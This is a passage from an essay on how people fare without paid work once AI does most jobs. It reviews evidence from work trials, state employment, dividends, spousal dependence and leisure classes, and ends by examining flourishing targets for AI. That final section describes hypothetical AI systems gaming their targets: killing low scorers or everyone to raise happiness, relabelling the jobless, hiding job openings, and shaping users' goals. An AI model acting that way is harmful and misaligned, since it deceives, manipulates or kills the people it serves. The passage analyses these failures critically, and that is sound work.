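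A day of work a week may not be enough for men, though. Unemployed men who worked up to eight hours got about 60% of the improvement associated with a full-time job. In a separate analysis of people with jobs, men working up to eight hours scored 0.67 points lower than full-timers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from roughly 1.5 points lower to 0.2 higher, so a day a week could be much worse for men than a full week. Life satisfaction rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale when unemployed men worked up to eight hours, but didn't rise significantly for women.

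Selection is also a problem, since someone recovering from depression may take a small job because they feel better. Kamerāde and colleagues adjusted for how much health problems limited people's work. They also found that mental health in one year mostly didn't predict working hours in the next. But interviews a year apart can miss a recovery in March that leads to a job in May. People who work one day a week may also have chosen it because it suits their family. If a government limited everyone to eight hours a week, many of them would want more.

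If the finding is right, it suggests that jobs help more through status than through routine. Eight hours of work can't give much structure to a week, but they do let someone say that they have a job.

Trials of the four-day week reduce full-time employees' hours without reducing their pay. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries for six months. The organizations first reorganized their work to make it more efficient. According to Gizmodo, employees had less burnout and more job satisfaction than before the trial, and than similar workers on five-day weeks. The gains were largest among people whose week shrank by at least eight hours. *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that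 sleeping better and feeling more able to do their work explained much of the employees' improvement.

Companies were not randomly assigned to the four-day week. HealthDay notes that they were already interested in it and may have cared more about their staff than other companies did. Employees also knew the purpose of the trial, and those who wanted to keep the extra day off had a reason to report that it was going well. A benefit is still plausible, since they got a free day at full pay. The trials suggest that many full-time workers could work a fifth fewer hours and be better off, but they can't show what would happen if those workers had no paid work at all.

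### Work that nobody needs

A government could respond to automation by sharing out the remaining hours of work or by creating jobs. Chan and colleagues list state-provided jobs as a possible substitute for ordinary employment but warn that people may come to depend on them. If machines could do nearly everything better, the people doing these jobs would know that many of them existed only for the workers' sake.

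None of the trials described here tested whether work still benefits people who think it isn't needed. The refugees believed that aid organizations needed their data. The Austrian organizers made a particular effort to create meaningful jobs, and the Conservation Corps built parks that people still visit.

In the Bangladesh experiment, the researchers presented the cash group's 450 taka as payment for answering the weekly survey, partly so that it wouldn't feel like a handout. The men still felt less valuable to their families, so paying people for a token task may not do much for them. But the survey took five minutes rather than a morning, and a longer task might have helped even if it had been equally unimportant.

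Other results from the camp suggest that usefulness may not matter so much. If workers had benefited mainly from serving their community, they should have felt more valued by it. They felt slightly more valued, but most of this effect disappeared once Hussam and colleagues accounted for how valued people felt by their families. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

Hussam and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Soffia, Wood and Burchell, in which 94% of workers in jobs that sociologists consider useless or alienating said their work was meaningful. This shows that outsiders are bad at judging which jobs feel pointless, but not that people can find meaning in a job they themselves believe to be pointless.

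The answer probably depends on which benefit a person gets from the job. A pointless job can still give someone a reason to get up and time with colleagues, but it can't give them the sense that others rely on them, and it will earn them respect at home only as long as their family sees it as a real job. A person may still be needed for a task that a machine does better. An elderly man, for example, may prefer a slow human visitor to a fast robot. But nobody needs a clerk to copy figures that software has already checked, and Gans's model predicts that this work would lose part of its meaning.

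Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment in Bangladesh. They would randomly assign workers to three groups with the same counting task, hours and pay, while a fourth group would get only the money. They would tell the first group that planners will use the results, the second that cameras already count more accurately, and the third that nobody will look at the sheets. If all three working groups felt equally well, and better than the cash group, make-work might be a reasonable policy. If the second and third groups felt no better than the cash group, a government could just pay people without requiring such work.

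## Groups that live without needing a wage

Most trials affect a few hundred people and leave the society around them unchanged. In a few populations, a government, a community fund or a spouse has supported many people at once, often for decades. Nobody assigned these people at random, so it is harder to tell what causes what. But their experience shows what happens when the provider runs short of money, or when two people disagree about who should be in charge.

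### State jobs in the Gulf

After the oil boom of 1974, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours shared much of their new wealth by giving citizens government jobs, while foreigners did most of the other work. Chan and colleagues report that by 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their national labor force in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates about 90%. Hani and Lopesciolo (2021), in *Understanding Saudi Private Sector Employment And Unemployment*, cite an estimate that Saudi men earn about twice as much in the public sector as they would in private firms, for less demanding work. People in these government jobs still have a timetable, colleagues and a title, so the Gulf mainly shows how people live with secure, light work rather than without work.

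Gulf citizens seem to live well. Around 2011, Gallup's *The United Arab Emirates at 40* classed 64% of Emiratis and 52% of foreigners living there as "thriving", meaning that they rated their present and future lives highly on a scale from 0 to 10. But citizens have more rights than foreigners, and plenty of money. Half of Emiratis said they lived comfortably on their income, compared with 30% of people in other high-income countries, according to The National's *Emiratis strive to thrive as conditions provide rosy picture*.

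Comparing public and private employees is a little more informative. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mikhaeil and Okulicz-Kozaryn, which found that public employees in Arab countries were happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. Security, higher pay and lighter workloads could each explain this, and people who get the best posts may already have had advantages. The study shows that a state can employ many people without making them miserable, but it doesn't show that the work itself benefits them.

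The National also reports that views about hard work or the job market were among the best predictors of thriving in every Gulf country except the Emirates, where the best predictors were income, faith and having "learned something interesting". Jobs may matter less to how people judge their lives where the state provides nearly all jobs, though one country's survey can't establish that.

Attractive public-sector jobs also give people a reason to stay unemployed until they can get one. In a 2015 survey, 78% of unemployed Saudis preferred to work in the public sector. Chan and colleagues, citing Hani and Lopesciolo, say that youth unemployment in the region is often voluntary for this reason. But Hani and Lopesciolo also blame a shortage of suitable jobs. About 70% of new jobs in Saudi Arabia in 2015–16 were low-skilled, while the unemployed were increasingly graduates, many of them women.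 A graduate who turned down a low-skilled job was not necessarily waiting for a public-sector one.

Being without a job may also carry less stigma in the wider region. Pinto and Graham (2021) found that men of prime working age who were out of the labor force were especially unhappy, stressed and angry in the United States, but much more content, in relative terms, in the Middle East and North Africa. They suggest this is because people there are used to unstable, informal work. That explanation probably fits Egypt better than the rich Gulf states, and the finding isn't specific to Gulf citizens.

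When oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, the arrangement became hard to afford. By 2016, wages took up 45% of Saudi government spending, the deficit had reached 17% of GDP, and about 250,000 new graduates were leaving university each year. The government relied more on a policy it had begun in 2011, which requires private firms to employ a minimum share of Saudis. The policy harmed some firms, and the rate at which firms closed rose from 19% to 28% in its first 16 months.

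But Saudis did move into private jobs. Jadwa Investment's *Saudi Labor Market Update* (2026) counts 2.55 million of them in the private sector at the end of 2025, up from fewer than 2 million in 2021. Unemployment among Saudis was 7.2%, down from about 12% for much of the period since 2001. *Jobs will depend on the Saudi Arabian private sector* (2022) reports that young people increasingly wanted private jobs, despite the lower pay and security. So decades of state employment hadn't left Saudis unable to do other work, although the quotas make it hard to know how many of them private firms would have hired by choice.

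When people objected to cuts in subsidies on necessities, Gulf governments often restricted civic life and became more repressive, according to research by Jim Krane that Chan and colleagues cite. A government funded by oil has less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt than one funded by its citizens' work. But these governments were authoritarian before the crash, so economic dependence may not have been the main reason people had so little say.

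### Casino and oil dividends

Since the late 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has paid all its members an equal share of the profits from its casino, whether or not they have a job. It keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up. When the payments began, researchers were already assessing 1,420 local children every year, about a quarter of them American Indian. In *Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology* (2003), Jane Costello and colleagues found that poor children had more psychiatric symptoms than others before the payments. Among those whose families then rose out of poverty, symptoms fell to the level of children who had never been poor. Behavioural problems improved, but anxiety and depression did not.

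In a 2010 follow-up, Randall Akee and colleagues estimated that an extra $4,000 a year gave children in the poorest households about one more year of schooling by age 21. They found no sign that parents worked less. This is fairly strong evidence, because families got the money for being Cherokee rather than for anything they had done, and the researchers could compare them with neighbours who got nothing. But the casino also brought jobs, and the clearest results concern children, who wouldn't have been working anyway.

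Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared the state with a weighted average of similar states, much as Kasy and Lehner did for Gramatneusiedl. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think some people worked less, while others found jobs because Alaskans had more to spend. That second effect depends on shops and restaurants needing more staff when they get more customers.

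Evidence from both payments suggests that people don't abandon work just because everyone around them gets a regular cheque. But a few thousand dollars a year can't replace a wage, and neither study provides much evidence about adults' sense of purpose. Even a permanent dividend may not be secure. In 2016, after the same fall in oil prices that hurt the Gulf, Alaska's governor cut the dividend to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have paid. But Alaskans could respond at the ballot box, and two years later they elected a governor who had promised larger payments.

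### Dependence on a spouse

People who live on a spouse's income may be content, especially if, like many mothers at home, they don't want a job. The drawbacks often become clear only when the marriage goes wrong. Chan and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Sayer and colleagues, which found that having a job made unhappy wives more likely to leave but had no such effect on satisfied ones. A wife's job had no comparable effect on whether her husband left.

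Someone who can afford to leave also has more bargaining power if they stay. Suppose a woman rates her life at 6 in her marriage, and expects that living alone would be a 5 with a wage and a 3 without one. If she has a wage, her husband can't let her life with him get worse than a 5 without risking a divorce. If she doesn't, he can let it sink almost to a 3. If he is considerate, she might not notice the difference for years, but without a wage she depends on him staying that way.

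Sayer and colleagues' result fits this account, though women may also look for a job partly because they expect their marriage to end.

Late divorce shows how much dependence can cost. Chan and colleagues cite Lin and Brown's finding that, after a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45% and men's by 21%. If both spouses had the same standard of living before, the man's is then about 44% higher than the woman's:

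(1 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.44.

Both spouses lose something in a divorce because two households cost more to run than one. Women probably lose more because many gave up years of paid work to raise children, which can lower their earnings even if they have a job when they divorce. The 45% average includes women who had worked throughout, so women who relied entirely on their husbands may well lose more.

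Married men who rely entirely on their wives' income report more psychological distress than those who earn about as much as their wives. The norm that husbands should provide is one likely reason, but some of these men may have stopped earning because they were ill or had lost a job.

An income in each person's own name would remove much of this imbalance at home. It would also make everyone dependent on whoever pays, which could be a state or the owners of AI systems.

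### When machines took over housework

Stevenson compares workers facing AI with twentieth-century housewives, who saw machines take over their work. Before washing machines and vacuum cleaners, women washed clothes by hand, beat rugs on a line and cooked from raw ingredients. At first the machines saved them less time than they should have, because families came to expect whiter shirts, cleaner floors and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together spend today.

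As housework became less necessary, many women began to wonder what it was for. In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name". She wanted women to use the time for education, civic life, creative work and paid jobs, not to go back to beating rugs. The share of American women in the labor force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. Stevenson expects AI to follow the same path in offices, first bringing shorter deadlines and higher standards, then a loss of purpose among people whose skills no longer seem special.

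The first stage of this history is easier to document than the second. Nobody surveyed housewives' sense of purpose before and after they bought a washing machine, and Friedan drew heavily on educated women, who had the most reason to feel that their abilities were wasted at home. Smaller families and better job opportunities would also have drawn women into paid work, even if they hadn't lacked a sense of purpose at home.

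It is also unclear whether the new roles made women happier. Women's life satisfaction in the US has fallen since the 1970s, among mothers at home as well as those with jobs. Marinescu suggests that society began to expect women to succeed at both work and family, so either choice could feel like a failure. The writer Germaine Greer objected that women had merely replaced one narrow measure of their worth, a perfect house, with another, a successful career.

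Many housewives found a way out through a paid job. People who lose their work to AI in a post-labor economy would need the other options on Friedan's list.

### Income and meaning across countries

In Stevenson's data, people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives but less likely to say they have a purpose. Oishi and Diener traced the gap in purpose to religion and argue that faith can give people meaning even in dire conditions. Stevenson also found that average income had little to do with whether people had felt proud of something the day before, had felt bored or had done something interesting.

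Marinescu warns that correlation isn't causation but reads the data as a sign that higher incomes may undermine meaning. Since 2024, however, the Japanese government has asked people to rate their sense of *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10, and people with higher incomes report slightly more of it. Income is more strongly linked to life satisfaction than to *ikigai*.

Richer people can be slightly more likely than poorer people in the same country to say their lives have a purpose, even when comparing countries makes money look harmful. For example, 95% of people in a poor, devout country might say their lives have a purpose, compared with 80% in a rich, secular one.

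In the Japanese survey, volunteering and taking part in community life were much more closely linked with *ikigai* than income was, though people with a strong sense of purpose may be more inclined to volunteer. Stevenson thinks the pursuit of income may crowd out volunteering, community life and churchgoing. If so, people who no longer had to earn a living might return to them. But they might not, since Americans who worked less during the OpenResearch cash trial didn't spend noticeably more time with friends or family.

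### Leisure classes and status

People who don't earn respect through a job may compete for it in less attractive ways. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, a 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier argues that people can live meaningful lives without work, but that they still need some way to win their peers' respect to do so. A job lets them win it by being skilled and useful. Collier fears that without jobs, respect would depend on belonging to the right group, and groups would become stricter about who belongs and how members behave.

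The courtiers of Louis XIV had money, leisure and some of the best theatre in Europe. Yet the duc de Saint-Simon, the most famous memoirist of Versailles, devoted much of his life to disputes about rank, including what magistrates could wear on their heads in front of dukes. The historian Antoine Lilti read what the hosts and guests of Paris salons wrote, and found that people there mostly exchanged political gossip.

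Collier's most useful case comes from *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), the sociologist Susan Ostrander's study of wealthy women in a Midwestern city who had grown up without expecting to have a job. They spent much of their time raising money for operas, hospitals and charities. About a third disliked this work but felt they had to do it, and few cared much whether it achieved anything. "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying," one of them said. If she was right, some people can enjoy work that they suspect nobody needs, at least when their friends treat it as important. Most of the women liked their lives, though their social circle was very small.

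The third case is the West End of Boston in the late 1950s, where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans. They had jobs but didn't look to them for status. Their lives revolved around relatives and childhood friends, who met most evenings and talked late into the night. The community was warm but also conformist, and a boy who did too well at school could expect to be bullied.

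These examples show that people without careers can become clannish, but not that the lack of a career is the reason. Collier chose the cases, and acknowledges that a world without work would not inevitably resemble Versailles. Its courtiers depended on the king for land and lucrative posts, so their rank could affect their income. West Enders were poor and had insecure jobs. Herbert Gans thought their distrust of outsiders was mostly a sensible response to these conditions, and saw it fading as conditions improved. If he was right, a secure income should make people less clannish.

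Adam Smith's view of friendship could support the same hope. He thought people could choose friends out of sympathy once they no longer needed allies and relatives to survive. Wages made this possible, and a guaranteed income could too. Collier answers that people would still need their friends and family for identity and respect, and that this dependence can be just as confining.

Whether that happens probably depends on how many other ways there are to earn respect. *Post-Work* (2026), a blog post, describes a more hopeful essay by the journalist Matt Yglesias, who concludes from nineteenth-century novels that an idle gentry can use its time well. Novels are weak evidence of how most of that class lived, but they are a reminder that not every leisure class lived like the court at Versailles, where a courtier who lost the king's favour had few other places to go. Willemyns, in *At least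 you're likable*, argues that an economy built on human relationships need not rank everyone on a single scale. For example, someone who is hopeless at chess can earn respect in a choir.

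## How far the findings apply to an economy without jobs

Chan and colleagues, four researchers at Google DeepMind, published their review in September 2026 to learn what people without jobs can teach us about an economy in which AI does most of the work. They compared the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, Gulf citizens and financially dependent spouses. Because the studies come from such different fields, the reviewers didn't follow a fixed protocol. They searched several databases, followed citations, looked for gaps and searched again. They favored meta-analyses, studies that follow people over time, trials and natural experiments, and they acknowledge that the final selection reflects their judgment.

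Chan and colleagues argue that how well people live without a job depends on three factors. The first is agency, meaning whether people chose to stop working and whether they keep control over their lives afterwards. The second is whether they can get the latent functions of work elsewhere. The third is social context, which covers the norm to work and the safety net. They conclude that purely material policies, such as a basic income, are "valuable but highly insufficient".

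All three factors are plausible, but comparing these groups can't show how much each one matters. Retirees are more likely than the unemployed to have chosen their situation, but they are also older, have more secure incomes and don't have to look for work. Choice can't explain the whole difference, because long-term unemployed Germans gained from retiring even when they had little say in it.

### Whether money would be enough

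Chan and colleagues are right that cash doesn't replace the latent functions of work, but that doesn't mean people with enough cash will be unhappy without jobs. Retirees are the largest group with an income but no job, and most of them are content with far less activity and social contact than workers have.

The reviewers also warn that people who live on redistributed money may lose agency, citing the Gulf states and dependent spouses. But Gulf governments mostly gave their citizens jobs, so their example is at least as much a reason to worry about state-provided work, which the reviewers suggest as an alternative while acknowledging this risk. And a basic income would give dependent spouses an income of their own.

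Their argument about norms is stronger. A monthly payment doesn't stop the neighbours from thinking that an able adult should have a job, but a pension more or less does, because people accept that pensioners don't work.

Chan and colleagues left out trials of basic income because most participants still needed to work and because the trials already get plenty of attention in debates about AI. But most of the Swedish lottery winners in the review still needed to work too, and it is odd to judge a policy without looking at trials of it, however well known they are. Including the trials would have made the conclusion less certain, because the German payments had lasting benefits for wellbeing and the American ones didn't. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that money may not be enough for everyone, especially where other people still expect them to work.

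*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) prefers a job guarantee to a basic income, which it warns could create a "meaning vacuum". Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, points out that this choice usually depends on an unstated assumption. Both policies give people an income, so a job guarantee is the better choice only if people can't find enough meaning outside work, and the experience of retirees suggests that many can.

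### Some people without jobs, or everyone

Chan and colleagues expect joblessness to become less shameful if everyone loses their job, but to stay shameful if AI displaces only some people. The first prediction relies on Clark's finding that unemployment hurt British people less when others around them were unemployed too. But Hajdu and Hajdu (2020), in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?*, list seven papers that found no support for this idea, about as many as found some.

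They also ran their own test on 130,264 people of working age in 19 European countries between 2002 and 2017. Because regions differ in ways that could affect how much unemployment hurts, such as benefit rules, they compared each region with itself in years of higher and lower unemployment. When a region's unemployment rate was 10 percentage points higher, the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people was 0.26 points wider. Clark and colleagues' trend line for German men implies it should have been 0.3 points narrower.

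The gap widened among people looking for work but hardly changed among those who wanted a job but weren't looking, although this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, high unemployment hurts mainly because jobs are hard to find, and that would stop mattering once nobody was looking for one.

People with jobs were also less satisfied when unemployment was high, by about 0.3 points for every 10 percentage points of unemployment. If unemployment rose from 5% to 15% in a workforce of 100, the 85 people who still had jobs would lose 0.3 points each, or about 26 in total. The ten who lost their jobs would drop by roughly 1.5 points each, or 15 in total. So most of the loss would fall on people who were still working. Those years included a severe recession, though, and workers might be less worried if AI were making the economy grow.

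The unemployment rate may be a poor measure of the norm to work. Roex and Rözer (2017), in *The Social Norm to Work and the Well-Being*, instead used surveys that asked whether unemployed people should have to take any job or be allowed to refuse. Unemployed men had lower wellbeing in countries where more people said the unemployed should have to take any job, especially if the men had been out of work for a long time. But Howley and Knight describe a study of 45 countries in which a strong work ethic was linked to lower wellbeing among retirees and disabled men without jobs, and not among the unemployed. Roex and Rözer think some unemployed people call themselves retired or disabled where unemployment carries more stigma, which could explain this result.

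Partial displacement therefore looks worse, at least for each person who loses a job. They would still face the norm to work, and would compete for fewer jobs. Partial displacement is also more likely for some time. Marinescu expects AI to replace office work well before physical work, so an accountant might lose their job while the plumber next door has more work than before.

The harm to each jobless person could grow as unemployment rises and then shrink as it approaches 100%. The later decline is a guess, because the highest regional rate in Hajdu and Hajdu's data was 33%. The harm might shrink because nobody would have to look for work and friends would be free at the same time. Chan and colleagues report that couples generally do better when partners retire together. But the norm that people should work can outlast the jobs, as it seems to have done in the Rohingya camps.

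Today's unemployed and retired people still know that society runs on human work, and universal displacement would also take that away. The economist Pascual Restrepo, quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!, writes that "we would not be missed" if AI could do everything, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

### Permanence, wealth and age

Most unemployed people expect to work again. If AI eliminates an occupation for good, an upturn won't bring those jobs back, and Chan and colleagues fear that this will make the psychological harm worse. The long-term unemployed tend to be more distressed. But permanence can also help, because people who retire can stop searching and make other plans. A permanent loss of work is probably worse for wellbeing than a temporary one if the replacement income is short-term or conditional on looking for a job, and better if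 people can rely on that income for life.

People in an economy without jobs are likely to fare better if they have more money. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, presumably because Europeans needed them less. Within the United States, unemployment harmed health less and raised the risk of suicide less in states with more generous benefits. The harm seen among unemployed people today therefore overstates what to expect in a rich economy that shares its wealth, but it is a fair guide to an economy that doesn't.

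The evidence on how young people would fare is mixed. Someone who has never worked has no career to miss, and the wealthy women Ostrander studied mostly liked their lives. But unemployment may do more lasting harm to people who experience it early. Kunze and Suppa found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm Revisited* that high local unemployment in Germany widened the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people at the start of working life.

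Young people seem to do better if they have an accepted role other than a job. According to the sociology magazine Contexts, students' advantage in life satisfaction is largest in countries with high unemployment. This advantage may not last in an economy without jobs, because many students study to get a job. Young people who leave school while their older siblings still have careers will probably fare worse than children born long after careers have ended.

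### When AI is better at the substitutes too

If Gans is right, unpaid work would also lose some of its meaning once AI could do it as well. The philosopher John Danaher describes a broader "severance problem", in which AI cuts the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, leaving them less to be proud of. Marinescu discusses his argument and responds with the example of the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great care and finds meaning in the cleaning itself. But somebody has to clean those toilets, and he knows that his work matters, so a better test would be whether he could be as content cleaning toilets that a robot had just cleaned.

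This difference from today worsens the forecast more for some activities than for others. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, and people still enjoy chess because they play it to test themselves against each other. Singing in a choir should be just as safe. Care is a mixed case, since a child may want a parent's company even if a machine gives better advice. Volunteering is probably most at risk, because people often do it to get something done for others. It is also the substitute for paid work with the best evidence for restoring collective purpose.

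Even if AI leaves the substitutes for paid work alone, people may not take them up. Wages get people out of the house, and Marinescu worries that nothing similar would push them towards the things that make their lives worth living. Stevenson reports that the time Americans spend with friends had already fallen from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, with most of the decline coming before the pandemic. Lack of free time may be one reason, and if so a world without work would help, but the OpenResearch cash trial gives little support for this.

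### Scripter's argument about particular lives

So far the question has been whether people could get what work provides from something else. Scripter (2026) argues in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that even if the world is full of other sources of meaning, they may be of little use to a particular person who has lost a job.

Scripter accepts that people in another society might not need work for a meaningful life. But what an activity means to someone depends on their society, and in ours a job is how people show that they contribute. Meaning also depends on a person's history, because people build up commitments over many years and can't simply decide to care as much about something else. He calls the result the accessibility problem.

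One of his examples is a long-haul trucker replaced by a self-driving truck. The trucker could take up something worthwhile, such as coaching football or learning the piano, but they have built a life and an identity around the road and may have neither the skills for these activities nor any interest in them. AI could make this worse by quickly eliminating whole occupations. If one haulage firm closes, its drivers can apply to another, but they can't if trucking itself has ended.

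Optimists think work matters so much now mainly because we have organised our lives around it. Susskind suggests that people may find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing. In a survey of adults in 17 advanced economies, only a quarter mentioned their job or career when asked what made their lives meaningful. Attitudes to work have also changed a lot. Ancient Thebes barred people from public office until they had kept out of trade for ten years. But the Thebans who kept out of trade could help run the city, a better substitute for a job than most people can expect. Danaher goes further and argues that most jobs are bad for people, who could find excellence, community and status in their leisure if they had more of it.

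The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to be exhausted by too much meaning rather than suffer from too little. But in *My talk at DeepMind* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he also predicts that many jobs will still require humans, so his optimism is about a world with more leisure, not one without work.

Scripter and Susskind disagree less than it seems. Susskind's main point is about a society in which most adults don't work, while Scripter limits his argument to the transition, when many people have lost their jobs and many others still have them. Both could be right, in which case losing a job would hurt a 50-year-old trucker in a way that their grandchildren wouldn't understand.

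Scripter's argument doesn't show how large that loss would be. Retirees also give up roles they have built their lives around, and most of them report little change in wellbeing. He could reply that they have finished a career, whereas the trucker's has become worthless. He could also say that people can adapt well and still have lost something, as a widow who remarries happily may still miss her first husband. That seems right, so high life satisfaction scores wouldn't prove that people had lost nothing. His argument also gives a reason to care about the speed of automation, since a slower change would let more people finish the careers they started.

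### What people would need to replace

The table below lists the main goods that work supplies. The last column rates the confidence that people would need a replacement for each one if paid work disappeared. "Low" means the evidence is weak or contradictory, so a good with a low rating could still turn out to be important.

| Good | Strongest evidence that losing it does harm | Best evidence that something else can supply it | Confidence |
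|---|---|---|---|
| Income and security | Plant closures increased depression far more in the US than in Europe, where safety nets are stronger | In the German cash trial, secure payments improved mental health for years | High |
| Status | Long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied on retiring, although they still had no job | Retirees feel almost as valued as workers | High while most people have jobs, low if nobody does |
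| Agency | Swedes who couldn't choose when to retire gained less from retiring | Pensions and an income in one's own name let people leave a bad job or marriage | Moderate |
| Collective purpose | People who feel less useful to others have worse mental health, though the causation could be reversed | Volunteering increased it in a German study that followed people over time | Moderate |
| Time structure | People with less of it have worse mental health, but giving refugees a work calendar made no difference | Volunteering increased it in a similar British study | Low |
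| Activity | Refugees with a job felt worse the longer it was since they had last worked | Most retirees are content with much less of it | Low |
| Social contact | Its link with mental health is weak once status and purpose are held constant | German cash recipients spent more time with friends | Low for contact at work |
| Mental exercise | Rohwedder and Willis linked early retirement to worse cognition, but later results conflict | In Sato and colleagues' natural experiment, retirement improved memory | Low |

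The rating for agency covers only people's control over their own lives. Work also gives people power over employers and governments, which need their labor. TIME's opinion piece *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* calls work most people's "primary bargaining chip". A basic income wouldn't replace that power, since people whom nobody needs as workers can't strike. Wellbeing surveys would be slow to detect the loss, because people can be satisfied with their lives for years before they need that power.

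## Ways to define flourishing as a target for AI

Officials who used the table of goods as a checklist could apply common sense. A developer who trains an AI system towards a target has to be more exact, because a powerful system may find ways of meeting the target that nobody intended. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to raise it. Life satisfaction surveys work fairly well today partly because hardly anyone gains by changing the answers.

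Developers could define flourishing by how happy people say they are, whether they get what they want, whether they have at least a minimum of each good on a list, or what options they really have. Writing each target as a simple formula makes it easier to see what a system would do if it followed the target literally.

### Happiness or life satisfaction

The simplest target is people's own ratings of their wellbeing. If *s* is a person's rating from 0 to 10 and there are *n* people, the system tries to raise

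*H* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

If the target is people's ratings of their own life satisfaction, nobody has to decide for others what a good life contains. These ratings also reflect harms that income figures miss, such as the drop in life satisfaction when people lose their jobs.

The choice between mood and life satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing affects what an AI would try to preserve. In the German diary study, unemployed people had good days but low life satisfaction. A system that maximized mood would have little reason to prevent mass unemployment, while one that maximized life satisfaction would have a strong reason to do so.

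Life satisfaction is a flawed target because it can rise when little more than a label changes, as seems to have happened when long-term unemployed Germans retired. An AI system could seek the same gain by getting governments to reclassify jobless people as retired. That might be kind, since the stigma of unemployment does harm. But a higher rating could mean either that someone has escaped a stigma or that they have given up on something they wanted, and lowering people's expectations may often be easier than improving their lives.

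A powerful AI told to maximize people's average life rating could even raise it by killing those with low ratings. Suppose three people rate their lives 8, 8 and 2. The average is 6, and it rises to 8 if the third person dies. Maximizing total happiness avoids this problem, but it could also lead an AI to kill people. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If pleasure were all that mattered, a superintelligent AI would have reason to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the AI would kill everyone to reuse the material.

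Even a system that kept people alive might give them nothing except good feelings. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that stimulates your brain so that you believe you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. He thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality. He later described someone whose friends, partner and children only pretend to love and admire them. The person is very happy and never finds out, but few parents would want such a life for their child.

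Researchers have tested a reversed version of Nozick's experience machine, in which people imagine learning that they are already in it. Most choose to stay, according to Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* So people may refuse to plug in mainly because they don't want to leave a familiar life. This weakens Nozick's claim about reality, but it doesn't make happiness an adequate target. People who are attached to their lives and commitments still care about something besides how they feel, and a system that maximized good feelings would have a reason to plug them in anyway.

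Nozick also noticed that totals and averages don't reflect the order of events. A life rated 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in successive decades has the same total as one rated 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, but most people would prefer the life that improves. A trucker whose career ends at 50 might have had a good life on average and still have reason to be unhappy that it is getting worse.

### Satisfied preferences

If people want real friends and not just the feeling of having them, a system could aim to give people what they want. A simple version is

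*P* = wishes fulfilled / wishes held,

though a serious one would give more weight to the wishes that matter most.

The evidence on non-workers gives this target some support, because people differ so much that any single prescription about work would be wrong for millions of them. How well mothers at home fare depends on whether they want a job, and workers disagree about whether they would give up their jobs for a secure income.

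The main difficulty is that people adapt their wishes to what they can get, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Suppose a woman who has lost her job has ten wishes, of which four are fulfilled, so *P* is 0.4. After two years she stops hoping for five of the others, and *P* rises to 4/5, or 0.8, although nothing in her life has improved. Something similar seems to have happened to the resigned families of Marienthal, who expected almost nothing. A system that maximized *P* could raise it this way, for example by never mentioning job openings to people who probably wouldn't get them.

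AI systems can also create the wishes they then satisfy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that acts on a person's stated goals while gradually making it harder for them to change those goals. Ruan concludes that people's choices are weaker evidence of what is good for them when the system offering the options also shapes their tastes.

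One remedy is to give more weight to the wishes people endorse on reflection. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call purely preference-based alignment "structurally inadequate" because preferences are unstable and often conflict with longer-term goals. They want AI systems that can resist a passing impulse when it conflicts with a goal the user has stated, provided users can choose whether to have such a system. This would help someone who means to write a novel but asks for something to watch every evening. It wouldn't help the woman who has given up hope, because she may sincerely endorse her lower expectations. It would also miss any latent functions of work that people don't realize they value.

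A more extreme failure appears in the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, which the online essay *Varieties of Doom* discusses. In the novella, an AI has orders to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", and it creates friends for each person. These friends are conscious beings who matter as much as the person does, but they exist only to fit into that person's life. Everyone gets the company they want, so nobody has to deal with a difficult colleague. Jahoda would have objected, because she valued contact with people one wouldn't have chosen.

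Nozick also rejected preferences as the ultimate standard. He thought contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. If he was right, a system can harm people by taking away something valuable even if it also takes away their desire for it.

### A list of goods with minimums

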